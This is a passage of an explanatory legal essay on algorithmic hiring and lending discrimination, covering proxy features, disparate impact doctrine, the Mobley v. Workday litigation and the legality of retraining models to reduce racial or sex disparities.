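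Which features count as proxies depends on what one takes discrimination to be. If discrimination means acting for a forbidden reason, only deliberately chosen proxies count. If it is enough that the trait caused the treatment, every definition of a proxy remains possible, and the choice among them depends on why the law protects the trait. Hellman argues that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently by these traits is especially likely to demean them. A feature is therefore a proxy if using it expresses much the same thing as using the trait itself. In her view, marking down graduates of a women's college does this. ZIP code is a closer case, because people associate exclusion by neighbourhood with the history of race. A preference for applicants whose parents did not go to college does not express anything like a preference by race, even if a university adopts it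 to admit more Black and Latino students.

Ana's gap probably falls near ZIP code on this scale, since many people associate a year's gap on a woman's CV with motherhood. The approach works less well for models with many features. If a program marks a woman down for an obscure combination of forty facts that together reveal her sex, no observer would recognise what the combination stands for, so it is hard to see how using it expresses anything. Under this approach, the proxies hardest to detect would be the least likely to count.

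Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some features are part of what sex or race is, not effects of it. One practical advantage of Hellman's approach is that a court often doesn't have to decide whether a feature is part of a trait or a proxy for it, because proxies get the same treatment as the trait. An employer that refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair would face the same burden whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it.

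### Correlated criteria in US courts

US courts generally distinguish a criterion from a trait that correlates with it. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension was due to vest after ten years' service. Firing him to avoid the pension would have broken a different statute, but the Supreme Court held that it was not age discrimination. Years of service and age tend to rise together, but a worker under 40 may have spent ten years at a firm that an older colleague has just joined. Prince and Schwarcz note that the Court left room for an exception. If an employer targets people with a certain pension status because it supposes they are older, pension status may be a proxy for age.

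The trial in *Hernandez*, the jury-selection case, had Spanish-speaking witnesses. The prosecutor said he removed Latino jurors because they had hesitated when he asked whether they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The leading opinion treated this reason as race-neutral because it divided jurors by their willingness to rely on the interpreter, and both groups could include Latinos and non-Latinos. But the opinion added that in some communities, speaking a particular language might have to count as a surrogate for race.

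A program's negative weight on years of service doesn't reflect an assumption about age, so the *Hazen Paper* exception would probably not apply, even if years of service predicted the outcome only because older people had received lower ratings. A claimant would have to show that someone at the company knew this and kept the feature for that reason, or else rely on disparate impact.

The law may treat a proxy differently when it affects almost nobody outside the group. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), the Court wrote that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews", meaning that a court can readily presume intent in such a case. Fagan would go further and hold anyone who knowingly uses a perfect or near-perfect substitute for a trait liable as if they had used the trait itself.

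Fagan also considers a case in which an applicant's high school reveals her race almost perfectly for the 20% of applicants whose schools are segregated, and much less well for the rest. He thinks a college that knows this and uses the feature anyway could be liable for disparate treatment, especially if grades and test scores would serve the same purpose. He expects the same result even if only 100 of 40,000 applicants went to segregated schools, because a place that goes to one applicant is lost to another. This is hard to reconcile with *Feeney*, under which knowing about an effect does not amount to intending it.

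### Inseparable criteria in UK and EU courts

UK courts treat a criterion as the protected characteristic if the two correspond exactly. The correspondence is exact if everyone the criterion disadvantages has the characteristic, even if some people with the characteristic are not disadvantaged. In the Eastleigh swimming pool case, only men lost out, but not all men did. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a bakery in Northern Ireland refused a gay customer's order for a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court found no direct discrimination because of sexual orientation. The bakery objected to the message, and people of every orientation support gay marriage, so the correspondence was not exact.

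The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict and, as Weerts and colleagues observe, less consistent. It found that a rule favouring married people can discriminate directly by sexual orientation where same-sex couples cannot marry. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical or religious signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large and conspicuous signs could be, since some religions require a head covering. The second ban would also affect people who are not religious, such as someone wearing a large political badge. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), however, the Court refused to treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin.

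*CHEZ* (2015) comes closest to the ZIP-code problem. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters more than six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where it said people tampered with them, and at an ordinary height elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she could not read her meter. The Court held that she could bring a claim, and that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents. It left the Bulgarian authorities to determine the company's reasons.

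Living in the district therefore did not have to match being Roma exactly, but the company's reason was essential. Weerts and colleagues cite *CHEZ* as a case about a decision-maker's mental process, not about inseparable criteria. When a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants from a postcode and nobody has thought about who lives there, *CHEZ* helps a claimant only if a court treats something in the model or its training data as the lender's reason.

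Weerts and colleagues concentrate on inseparable criteria because a claimant can rely on them without proving anyone's reasons. They would require her to prove that the feature, or combination of features, has an inextricable link to the protected characteristic (capacity) and that the model applied it in a way that significantly worsened her result (use). If she proves both, the employer generally cannot defend the model by showing that it predicts well.

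Ordinary statistics can miss a feature's capacity to act as a proxy. In US census records for 48,842 people, Weerts and colleagues measured how much each feature reveals about sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271. But the value "husband" applies to 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" applies to 2,328 women and three men. The score is low because the feature's other values, such as "not in family", reveal very little about sex. A model that penalised wives would therefore have an almost exact proxy for some women and a loose one for the rest.

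According to Weerts and colleagues, a link that holds only for a subgroup can be enough for direct discrimination. The women who left Hill before 2000 could use this argument, because the full one-point deduction falls on 40 people, and the combination of school and year explains why all of them are women. A younger woman from another school loses 0.58 points, but so do 100 men, so she would probably have to claim indirect discrimination, which the employer can try to justify. The two women would therefore have different claims, even though the same model marked them both down because of the same managers' bias.

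Weerts and colleagues give a similar example involving a boys' school that later admitted girls. They suggest that an employer discriminates directly if it requires applicants to have attended the school and to be above a certain age, since only men can meet both requirements. This doesn't quite fit the UK rule as they state it, because men who went to other schools are also excluded. Courts have not decided how complicated a combination can be and still count as a criterion.

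Exact correspondence in the data cannot be enough. With enough features, almost every applicant falls into a group of her own, and a group of one always corresponds exactly to one sex. In the census records, all 23 people born in Laos have the same recorded race. Weerts and colleagues think a court would be unlikely to accept country of birth as a proxy for race here, because the group is tiny and there is no reason to think its members would have been born elsewhere if their race had been different. They conclude that courts want a deterministic link, where the criterion would not have applied to the claimant but for her protected characteristic. The women from Hill can show this because the school would not have admitted them if they had been boys.

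Ana's gap is not an exact match for sex, but a model with more features might use a closer proxy. If it had the dates and employer for each job, it could distinguish people who returned to the same employer after a year from people who resigned to travel, and most of the first group might be mothers. That would not satisfy a UK court applying the rule in *Lee*, because the match would still be inexact. Ana would have a better chance under the reasoning in *WABE*.

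### Proxies that help a group

The same definitions apply when someone chooses a feature to help a group. Since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, a university that wants a racially diverse class might give weight to ZIP code, high school or parents' income. Fagan points out that the method can also be used to harm a group. A college that wanted fewer East Asian students could mark down applicants who combine high test scores with many hours of volunteering, if that combination was common among East Asian applicants.

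Fagan would largely ignore intentions and compare models by their "proxy power", roughly how much of the outcome a protected trait explains indirectly through the model's features. Among other tests, he suggests that a lender add race to its model and see how much more of the variation in repayment the model then explains. If the share explained rises from 65% to 70%, race accounts for the extra five points, and a rival model with a bigger rise would count as more discriminatory.

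This measure fails for strong proxies, as Fagan's bank example shows. Surname changes and joint accounts already explain all the variation in default, so adding marital status explains nothing more, and a model made entirely of proxies appears to have no proxy power. His simpler rule, that a proxy should be removed if the model is just as accurate without it, is more convincing. In his example, an employer that stops using applicants' college majors hires 50 men and 50 women instead of 60 men and 40 women, with the same expected profit.

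The US government has instead made intention the test. In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies a memorandum with guidance for recipients of federal funds, including universities. Hellman quotes its warning about neutral criteria that function as proxies, such as "lived experience", "cultural competence" and geographic targeting. Under the memorandum, these are unlawful if someone designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics. Courts do not have to follow this reading of the law. Hellman considers it unsettled whether a neutral criterion becomes a proxy just because someone intends to use it for its link to race.

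Under the memorandum's test, an employer that never thought about mothers could keep using Ana's gap penalty. But a federally funded hospital that removed gaps from its hiring model to interview more mothers might have to justify the change.

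## Disparate impact and the cause of a group disparity

Ana can bring a disparate impact claim even if she never finds anyone who marked her down because she is a woman. The court asks whether one of the employer's practices caused the difference between men's and women's results, so nobody has to imagine how Ana would have fared as a man. She has to separate the effect of the practice from everything else that makes the two groups' results differ, and the employer can respond that it needs the practice.

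### *Griggs* and the 1991 Act

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined its Black workers to its lowest-paid department. It already required a high school diploma for its better jobs, and on the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it added two aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate.

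In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Duke Power could have defended its job requirements, which included a high school diploma, by showing that they measured ability to do the work. But white employees hired without diplomas before the requirements took effect were doing the same jobs well.

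In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder to win by requiring the claimant to prove that a practice lacked justification. Congress reversed that in 1991 when it wrote the doctrine into Title VII. Once the claimant proves that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer must now prove business necessity. Even if the employer does, the claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative.

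### Measuring the disparity in Ana's case

In 1978 the federal agencies that enforced employment discrimination law adopted a rule of thumb. Divide one group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group, and treat a result below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Ana's employer invites 30% of women and 50% of men:

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, which is below 0.8.

The ratio does not account for chance. An employer that invites five of ten men and three of ten women also has a ratio of 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 20 percentage points only about four times in a thousand. The ratio can also obscure large differences in rejection rates when most applicants are invited. If an employer invites 96% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.83, but women are rejected five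 times as often as men.

Ana must also show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Suppose an expert reruns all 200 applications without the gap penalty, and the model now invites 54 men and 46 women. The difference falls from 20 points to 8, so the penalty accounts for 12 points and the skill ratings for the rest. The expert couldn't run this experiment on a recruiter who weighs skill and gaps in her head.

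The effects of separate features do not always add up to the total disparity. If biased managers had also taken a point off Ana's skill rating, either correcting the rating or removing the gap penalty would be enough to get her an interview, so each correction would account for her whole rejection. If many women are in her position, the separate effects add up to more than the total. In a model with thousands of interacting weights, there may be no correct way to divide the disparity between them, and the claimant would need the statutory exception for processes that cannot be separated.

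The employer cannot cancel out the effect of a screening model by favouring women later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion passed a written test at about 68% of the white rate. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let the people who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the test had ended their chances of promotion.

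### How much a claimant has to explain

Betty Dukes and other women sued Walmart on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees. The company left most decisions on pay and promotion to local managers, and women did worse on both. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let them sue as one class because thousands of managers had made their own decisions, so the question "why was I disfavored" would have no common answer. The Court distinguished this from a case where an employer gives every applicant the same biased test. A hiring model looks much more like that test than like Walmart's managers.

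*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) concerned a state agency that had awarded tax credits for low-income housing disproportionately in Black areas of Dallas. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but called for "robust causality", so that defendants would not be liable for "racial disparities they did not create". The case then failed in the trial court, partly because the claimant had challenged the agency's general use of discretion without identifying a specific policy that caused the disparity.

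The better reading of robust causality is that the defendant's policy must turn a difference between groups into a lost opportunity, even if the defendant did not cause that difference. Otherwise *Griggs* would have come out the other way, because Duke Power had not created North Carolina's unequal schools. Ana's employer might argue that it did not create the disparity because women had longer gaps before they applied, but its gap penalty turns those gaps into lost opportunities.

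The UK Supreme Court requires less explanation of a disparity. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test to be eligible for promotion. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and the pass rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger candidates. Nobody could say why. The court held that claimants do not have to explain why a practice puts their group at a disadvantage, as long as they prove that it does and that they suffered the disadvantage themselves. An employer can still defeat an individual claim by showing that the person failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing the test.

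This rule suits opaque models, because a claimant could show that a model fails women more often without finding out which feature is responsible. If Ana challenged only the gap penalty, a woman with no gap and a skill rating of 4 could not join her, since the penalty did not lower that woman's score. If Ana challenged the whole model, that woman might have a claim too.

### Correlation as a defence

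Of the parts of the doctrine, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst worry most about the employer's defence. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), they argue that a court that accepts the target as job related will usually have to accept the model too, because the developer fitted it to predict that target. Ana's employer could cite the correlation between gaps and lower ratings as proof that the penalty is job related, but every feature in a fitted model would pass the same test.

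In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim calls the doctrine "a poor fit" for similar reasons. She would make employers defend the data and method behind a model instead of letting them rely on the correlation the model was built to find.

The Hill School model accurately predicted ratings that were biased against women. A court that asked only whether the model predicted its target would have to uphold the model despite this bias.

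Courts have a precedent for asking more. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill tried to justify its employment tests by comparing workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used. Ana could use *Albemarle* to attack a model fitted to managers' ratings. The case would help her less if the model were fitted to something an employer can count, such as sales, even if customers' prejudices influenced the figures.

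### Whether models are easier to test than people

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, take almost the opposite view. (This is Yunsieg Kim, not Pauline Kim.) They argue that disparate impact law suits models better than it suits the people it was designed for. A manager's judgement may vary with mood, fatigue and the order of the CVs, and nobody can rerun it. They describe algorithms as consistent, replicable and "flat", meaning that a model is one fixed process without a person's competing motives. A claimant can run the model on a population and measure the difference in results by race, even if nobody understands how the model works.

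They overstate how predictable models are. They call the outputs of algorithms deterministic, but elsewhere accept that the same AI system can produce different outputs from the same input. Their argument requires only that the overall rates stay stable, because randomness can defeat an individual's legal claim without preventing anyone from measuring a difference between groups.

Stable rates depend on the model, the instructions and the settings staying the same. In the audits by Keita and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran, the role given to a language model and the order of the candidates both affected the results, so in these respects a language model resembles the tired manager. A developer may also have replaced the model before a claimant's expert can test it.

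A model's disparate impact also depends on the pool of applicants it is used on. Ana's model would produce no difference between men and women in a pool where both had the same skill ratings and the same gaps. To run it "on a population", an expert needs data on the real applicants or a realistic imitation of them, including their race, sex or age, which many employers do not record.

This also limits one of Kim and Eisler's proposals, to let testers sue after sending a company fictitious applications. Pairs of CVs that differ only in the name can reveal disparate treatment, but Ana's model would pass every such test because it never receives a name. To find its disparate impact, the testers would have to send men's and women's CVs that differed as real ones do, including in their gaps.

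Kim and Eisler's argument about flatness is weakest where several systems work together. They themselves describe a chain in which one program takes in applications, another parses CVs and a third gives the final score, and they say applicants cannot tell which one caused a disparity. A recruiter may then follow some scores and ignore others.

They also expect opacity to hurt employers, because a company that can't explain its model will struggle to prove that the model is necessary. That seems too optimistic, since the 1978 federal guidelines let employers validate a test by showing statistically that it predicts job performance, without explaining why. An employer with a good study of that kind might successfully defend a model that its own engineers didn't understand.

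Kim and Eisler are more convincing about why so few claimants have won. Applicants often do not know that a model screened them, and they see only their own result. Besides rights for testers, Kim and Eisler propose that employers, lenders and landlords report outcomes by protected group, and that regulators be allowed to see aggregate results. These reforms would provide data that claimants now have to sue to obtain, even though they can hardly start a lawsuit without it.

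### Equally accurate alternatives

Many different sets of weights can give a model nearly the same total error, because features carry overlapping information and because two models can make equally many errors about different people. Retraining the same kind of model from different starting weights can be enough to produce one that is equally accurate but rejects different applicants.

Suppose 40 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women who applied to Ana's employer were suitable. A second model uses a short work sample instead of career gaps.

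| | Current model | Work-sample model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men invited | 50, of whom 35 are suitable | 42, of whom 31 are suitable |
| Women invited | 30, of whom 25 are suitable | 38, of whom 29 are suitable |
| Suitable people invited | 60 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong decisions | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The employer would interview the same number of people and find the same number of suitable ones with either model. The current model more often rejects suitable women and invites unsuitable men than the other model does.

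Emily Black, Pauline Kim, Barocas and others argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that equally accurate but less discriminatory models will often exist. This weakens the defence that Barocas and Selbst feared. The employer may need a model that is right 80% of the time, but if several models are that accurate, it has no obvious need for the one that rejects the most women.

The statute still leaves the claimant to find the alternative. Ana would need the employer's data, an expert and a way to measure who was suitable, while the developer could compare hundreds of models before choosing one. Black and colleagues therefore propose giving developers and deployers a legal duty to make a reasonable search for alternatives. Courts could make a smaller change by treating an employer's failure to search as evidence against its claim of necessity.

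An alternative model can also look better than it is. With only 200 test cases, a model that makes 38 mistakes is hard to distinguish from one that makes 42. A developer who tries a thousand models on the same people will find some that, by luck, select men and women at similar rates, and the gap may return with the next year's applicants. The developer should confirm the result on people whose records were not used in the search. Even then, after *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), some lawyers doubt whether an employer may choose a model for its effect on a protected group.

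### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on these questions has run since February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday rather than the companies he had applied to for jobs. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. By his account, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications, and every one rejected him.

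The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him file another. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), he had not said whether the tools screened people by the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on his second attempt in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could count as an agent if its customers had handed it the traditional work of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's seller would not be liable, because the program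 takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone from historically Black colleges, while the employers using it do not. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, nobody would be liable. The employers would make the decisions without sharing the vendor's forbidden reason.

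Lin also dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged only that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, which is not the same as intending them. She did find it plausible that the tools could detect his race and age from his degree and his graduation in 1995. If the evidence later shows that Workday intended to discriminate, Mobley may ask to bring the claims back. The district court considered only the company's intent and did not discuss whether a program could itself intend to discriminate.

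Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed and accepted the screening tools as a particular practice. She compared Mobley's rejections to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him. She cited the number of rejections, his allegations of biased training data, and the timing of the rejections as evidence that the tools caused them. One company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied.

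This was enough for a complaint, but it would be weak evidence at trial. Because one man received all hundred rejections, something else in his CV that employers disliked could explain every one of them. Rejections of a hundred different men would be stronger evidence. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a program sent it, but the program may have applied a simple rule that the employer wrote, such as requiring a licence. In that case, Workday's position would be closer to the spreadsheet company's.

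The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join his age discrimination claim. The order covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. Workday said that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the period.

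Workday argued that its customers used different features in different ways. Lin replied that Mobley had alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system, and that its effect on older people was a common question. Kim and Eisler cite this reply as proof that an algorithm is the kind of single practice that was missing in *Dukes*. But Lin was applying a lenient test to allegations, and she expressly left Workday free to show later that its system does not work in a unified way.

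The 2025 order also changes what each applicant has to prove about cause. Someone who wants a court to stop a discriminatory practice need only show that she had to compete on an unequal footing and intends to apply again. Whether she was qualified or would have got the job matters only if she wants damages. The order separates the cause of the group's disadvantage, which all the applicants can prove together, from the cause of each person's rejection.

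Workday next argued that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, as federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta had held. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The age statute still gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does, because an employer accused of disparate impact need only prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

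The March ruling also dismissed, with permission to amend, a disability claim by an applicant who has asthma and has survived cancer. The complaint had not explained how Workday's tools could discriminate against her. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing doubted that screening software could tell from an application that someone had cancer. The applicants then amended their complaint to allege that the tools used interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin let the claim go ahead on 22 June. The alleged mechanism is almost the same as Ana's gap penalty, with illness in place of maternity.

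The June ruling also revived the claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin found a sufficient link to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She held that under California law Workday is responsible for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers are liable. She struck one applicant's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

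Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its technology uses only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. That would help against a claim of intentional discrimination but not against one of disparate impact. Ana's employer could truthfully make the same statement about its model.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The applicants challenge three features. One compares CVs with job postings, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features on different data, and that each customer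 decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

If Workday is right, the process Kim and Eisler call "flat" is a set of products in many configurations. That would not necessarily defeat the applicants' case, because an expert could test each feature separately, and a feature with the same weights at every employer could still be a single practice. It would be much harder to treat all three features as one practice.

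Workday also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data in the case do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, in their statements about 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not.

This comparison is a good idea, but the evidence is too crude to settle much, because most applicants of any age get rejections or silence from most employers. A useful test would compare how much worse older applicants do than younger ones at the 112 employers and at the others. If the age gap were the same in both groups, the features would probably not be its cause. A larger gap at the 112 might still have another cause, since employers that choose AI screening may differ in other ways. Bot Mutiny gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing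 on both motions.

### Federal retreat and state law

The federal government has largely stopped helping claimants like Mobley. After Executive Order 14281, the April 2025 order against disparate impact, the EEOC told its staff that by the end of September 2025 they should close pending charges that relied only on this theory. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the statute that bans race discrimination by recipients of federal funds. Private claimants lost the right to sue under those regulations in 2001, so only the government could enforce them after that.

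An executive order can't repeal a statute, however, so the 1991 provision remains in Title VII. Private claimants can still use it, even though the Justice Department questioned its constitutionality in a June 2026 opinion. Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration can withdraw such opinions. For now, claimants may be hurt more by the loss of information. The EEOC can demand records from an employer before anyone files a lawsuit, while an applicant who suspects a model usually has only a rejection email.

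Disparate impact law varies outside employment. In housing, the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so the housing department's January 2026 proposal to withdraw its own regulation could not abolish it. Disparate impact is less secure in credit, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention effects and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers them. Lenders have had to consider effects mainly because of a federal regulation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove them from it. A borrower rejected by a lending model may therefore have a weaker claim than a job applicant rejected by a hiring model, even if the two models use the same features.

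Some states have taken the opposite approach. Kim and Eisler cite an Illinois statute that makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. The regulations require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, and a court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias and what it did about the results. Since Lin's June ruling, applicants in other states may also be able to use California law against a vendor that runs its tools from California.

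## Whether correcting a disparity is itself a decision because of race

If an employer changes its model to reduce a disparity in the results, people who lose out from the change may sue too. Suppose a hiring model has no field for race and invites 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants to interview. Nobody at the company thought about race when adopting the model, so a claim of disparate treatment would probably fail. Then a manager sees the figures and has the model retrained to narrow the gap. A white applicant rejected by the new model can point to the manager, who did think about race when ordering the retraining.

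Banks and colleagues note that a model can produce a racial disparity, including by relying on proxies, without any human decision-maker considering race. A person who picks a different model to shrink the disparity does consider race. Banks and colleagues fear that the Supreme Court's recent decisions put this person in more legal danger than an employer who leaves the disparity alone.

### *Ricci* and the firefighters' exam

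In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had given its firefighters a promotion exam. White candidates did better as a group, and the city would have promoted no Black firefighters if it had used the results. It discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued under Title VII and won.

The Supreme Court held that an employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The difference in pass rates was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exam was not job related or the city had refused an equally good alternative with less impact. The Court found no strong evidence of either.

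This result is hard to reconcile with *Bostock*'s method of changing one thing at a time. If one of the successful white candidates had been Black, with the same score, that one change would probably not have removed the disparity, so the city would still have discarded the results and he would still have lost his promotion. The city was reacting to the racial pattern of everyone's scores, and the Court still found disparate treatment. Someone who retrains a model to narrow a racial gap is also reacting to such a pattern.

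Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the Court had only postponed the bigger question of whether disparate impact rules violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In his view, the rules "place a racial thumb on the scales" because they make employers examine the racial outcomes of their policies and act on them. He predicted a conflict between the doctrine and equal protection, and suggested that the doctrine might survive as a tool for finding hidden intentional discrimination. His concurrence was not binding, and the majority expressly left the constitutional question open.

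### From admissions to voting maps

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A government that classifies people by race must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and methods narrowly fitted to it. The Court said its precedents had recognised only two such purposes outside higher education: preventing imminent danger in prisons, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the Constitution or a statute. The ruling binds public universities, and private ones that take federal money. It did not decide what Title VII allows private employers to do. It also concerned decisions that took each applicant's own race into account, which a retrained model might not do.

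In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a correction that a court had prompted. In 2022 a federal judge held that Louisiana's congressional map, which had only one majority-Black district out of six, probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The state drew a second majority-Black district, and other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination. The justices struck it down by six votes to three. They held that Section 2 had never required the second district, because the statute imposes liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

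Congress had amended Section 2 in 1982 so that voters could win by showing discriminatory results. In dissent, Justice Kagan accused the majority of turning the effects test that Congress commanded into "a purpose test, as preferred by this Court". *Callais* binds courts in redistricting cases under Section 2 and does not change Title VII. But Banks and colleagues point out that if even such a clear instruction from Congress to consider racial effects could not justify Louisiana's map, the weaker foundations of disparate impact law elsewhere may not justify similar measures either.

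### The Justice Department's opinion

Six weeks after *Callais*, the Justice Department applied that decision's reasoning to employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June and addressed to the chair of the EEOC, says that an unequal effect can create liability only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. An employer would need only a rational business purpose for its practice, and ordinary requirements would count as job related unless they were arbitrary. The claimant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative with less impact would serve the employer equally well at no greater cost.

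Ana's gap penalty would probably pass this test, since an employer can easily give a plausible reason to prefer applicants with recent experience. More generally, claimants most need disparate impact doctrine when a model produces a disparity nobody intended, and it would help them least in those cases.

This is a strained reading of the law. In *Griggs*, the Court ruled against Duke Power although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that those findings were controversial and there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That may be true of Duke Power, but the justices wrote that good intent does not excuse a practice, and Congress later put "causes a disparate impact" into the statute without mentioning intent. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers that the Office's opinion neither amends Title VII nor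 binds courts. Its direct influence is on the EEOC, and it does not address age claims like Mobley's.

### Ho and Xiang against Pauline Kim

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat most methods of making models fairer as affirmative action, which is unlawful without a special justification. They doubt it would help a developer to argue that race is only one of many features. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's practice of giving underrepresented minorities 20 points out of 150, even though the university also considered grades, test scores and much else.

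Ho and Xiang find a legal basis for correcting disparities in cases on government contracts, where courts have allowed some racial preferences to remedy discrimination in which the government played a part. A developer would have to estimate how much of a disparity the organisation had caused and correct only that much. If biased managers at a public agency caused 8 points of a 20-point gap, the agency could justify correcting 8 points. This approach gives organisations a reason to investigate their own past, and it matches the remedial purpose that the Court still accepts. But Ho and Xiang admit that a new organisation with no record of discrimination may be unable to justify any correction, even if its developers can see before launch that the model will be biased. An agency that trains its model on another organisation's hiring data would have a similar problem.

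Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that this analysis starts in the wrong place, because a court should first ask whether a correction discriminates against anyone. Employers routinely collect data on race, and courts have let them try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. Since a developer could reasonably have made different choices and produced a different model, there is no single correct model, and someone whom the fairer model rejects cannot claim he was entitled to the earlier model's results. On this view, removing an arbitrary obstacle does not prefer one group over another. Kim accepts that some corrections are probably unlawful and that the legality of others is unclear.

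Kim's point about entitlement is true, but it is not enough to show that a correction is lawful. Ana was not entitled to an interview either, and the employer still may not refuse her one because of her sex. Kim also needs her other argument, that a correction does not treat any individual differently because of race. How well that argument works depends on what the developer does.

### Four responses to a disparity

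Measuring selection rates by race does not change anyone's score, so it treats no applicant differently. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that the EEOC's guidelines inject "racial considerations" into the evaluation of nearly all employment practices, partly because an employer must check its results for disparities. But the Office does not call the check itself discriminatory. That would be odd, because it accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and those statistics have to be collected. The legal risk arises if the employer then changes its model and a claimant uses the study to show why.

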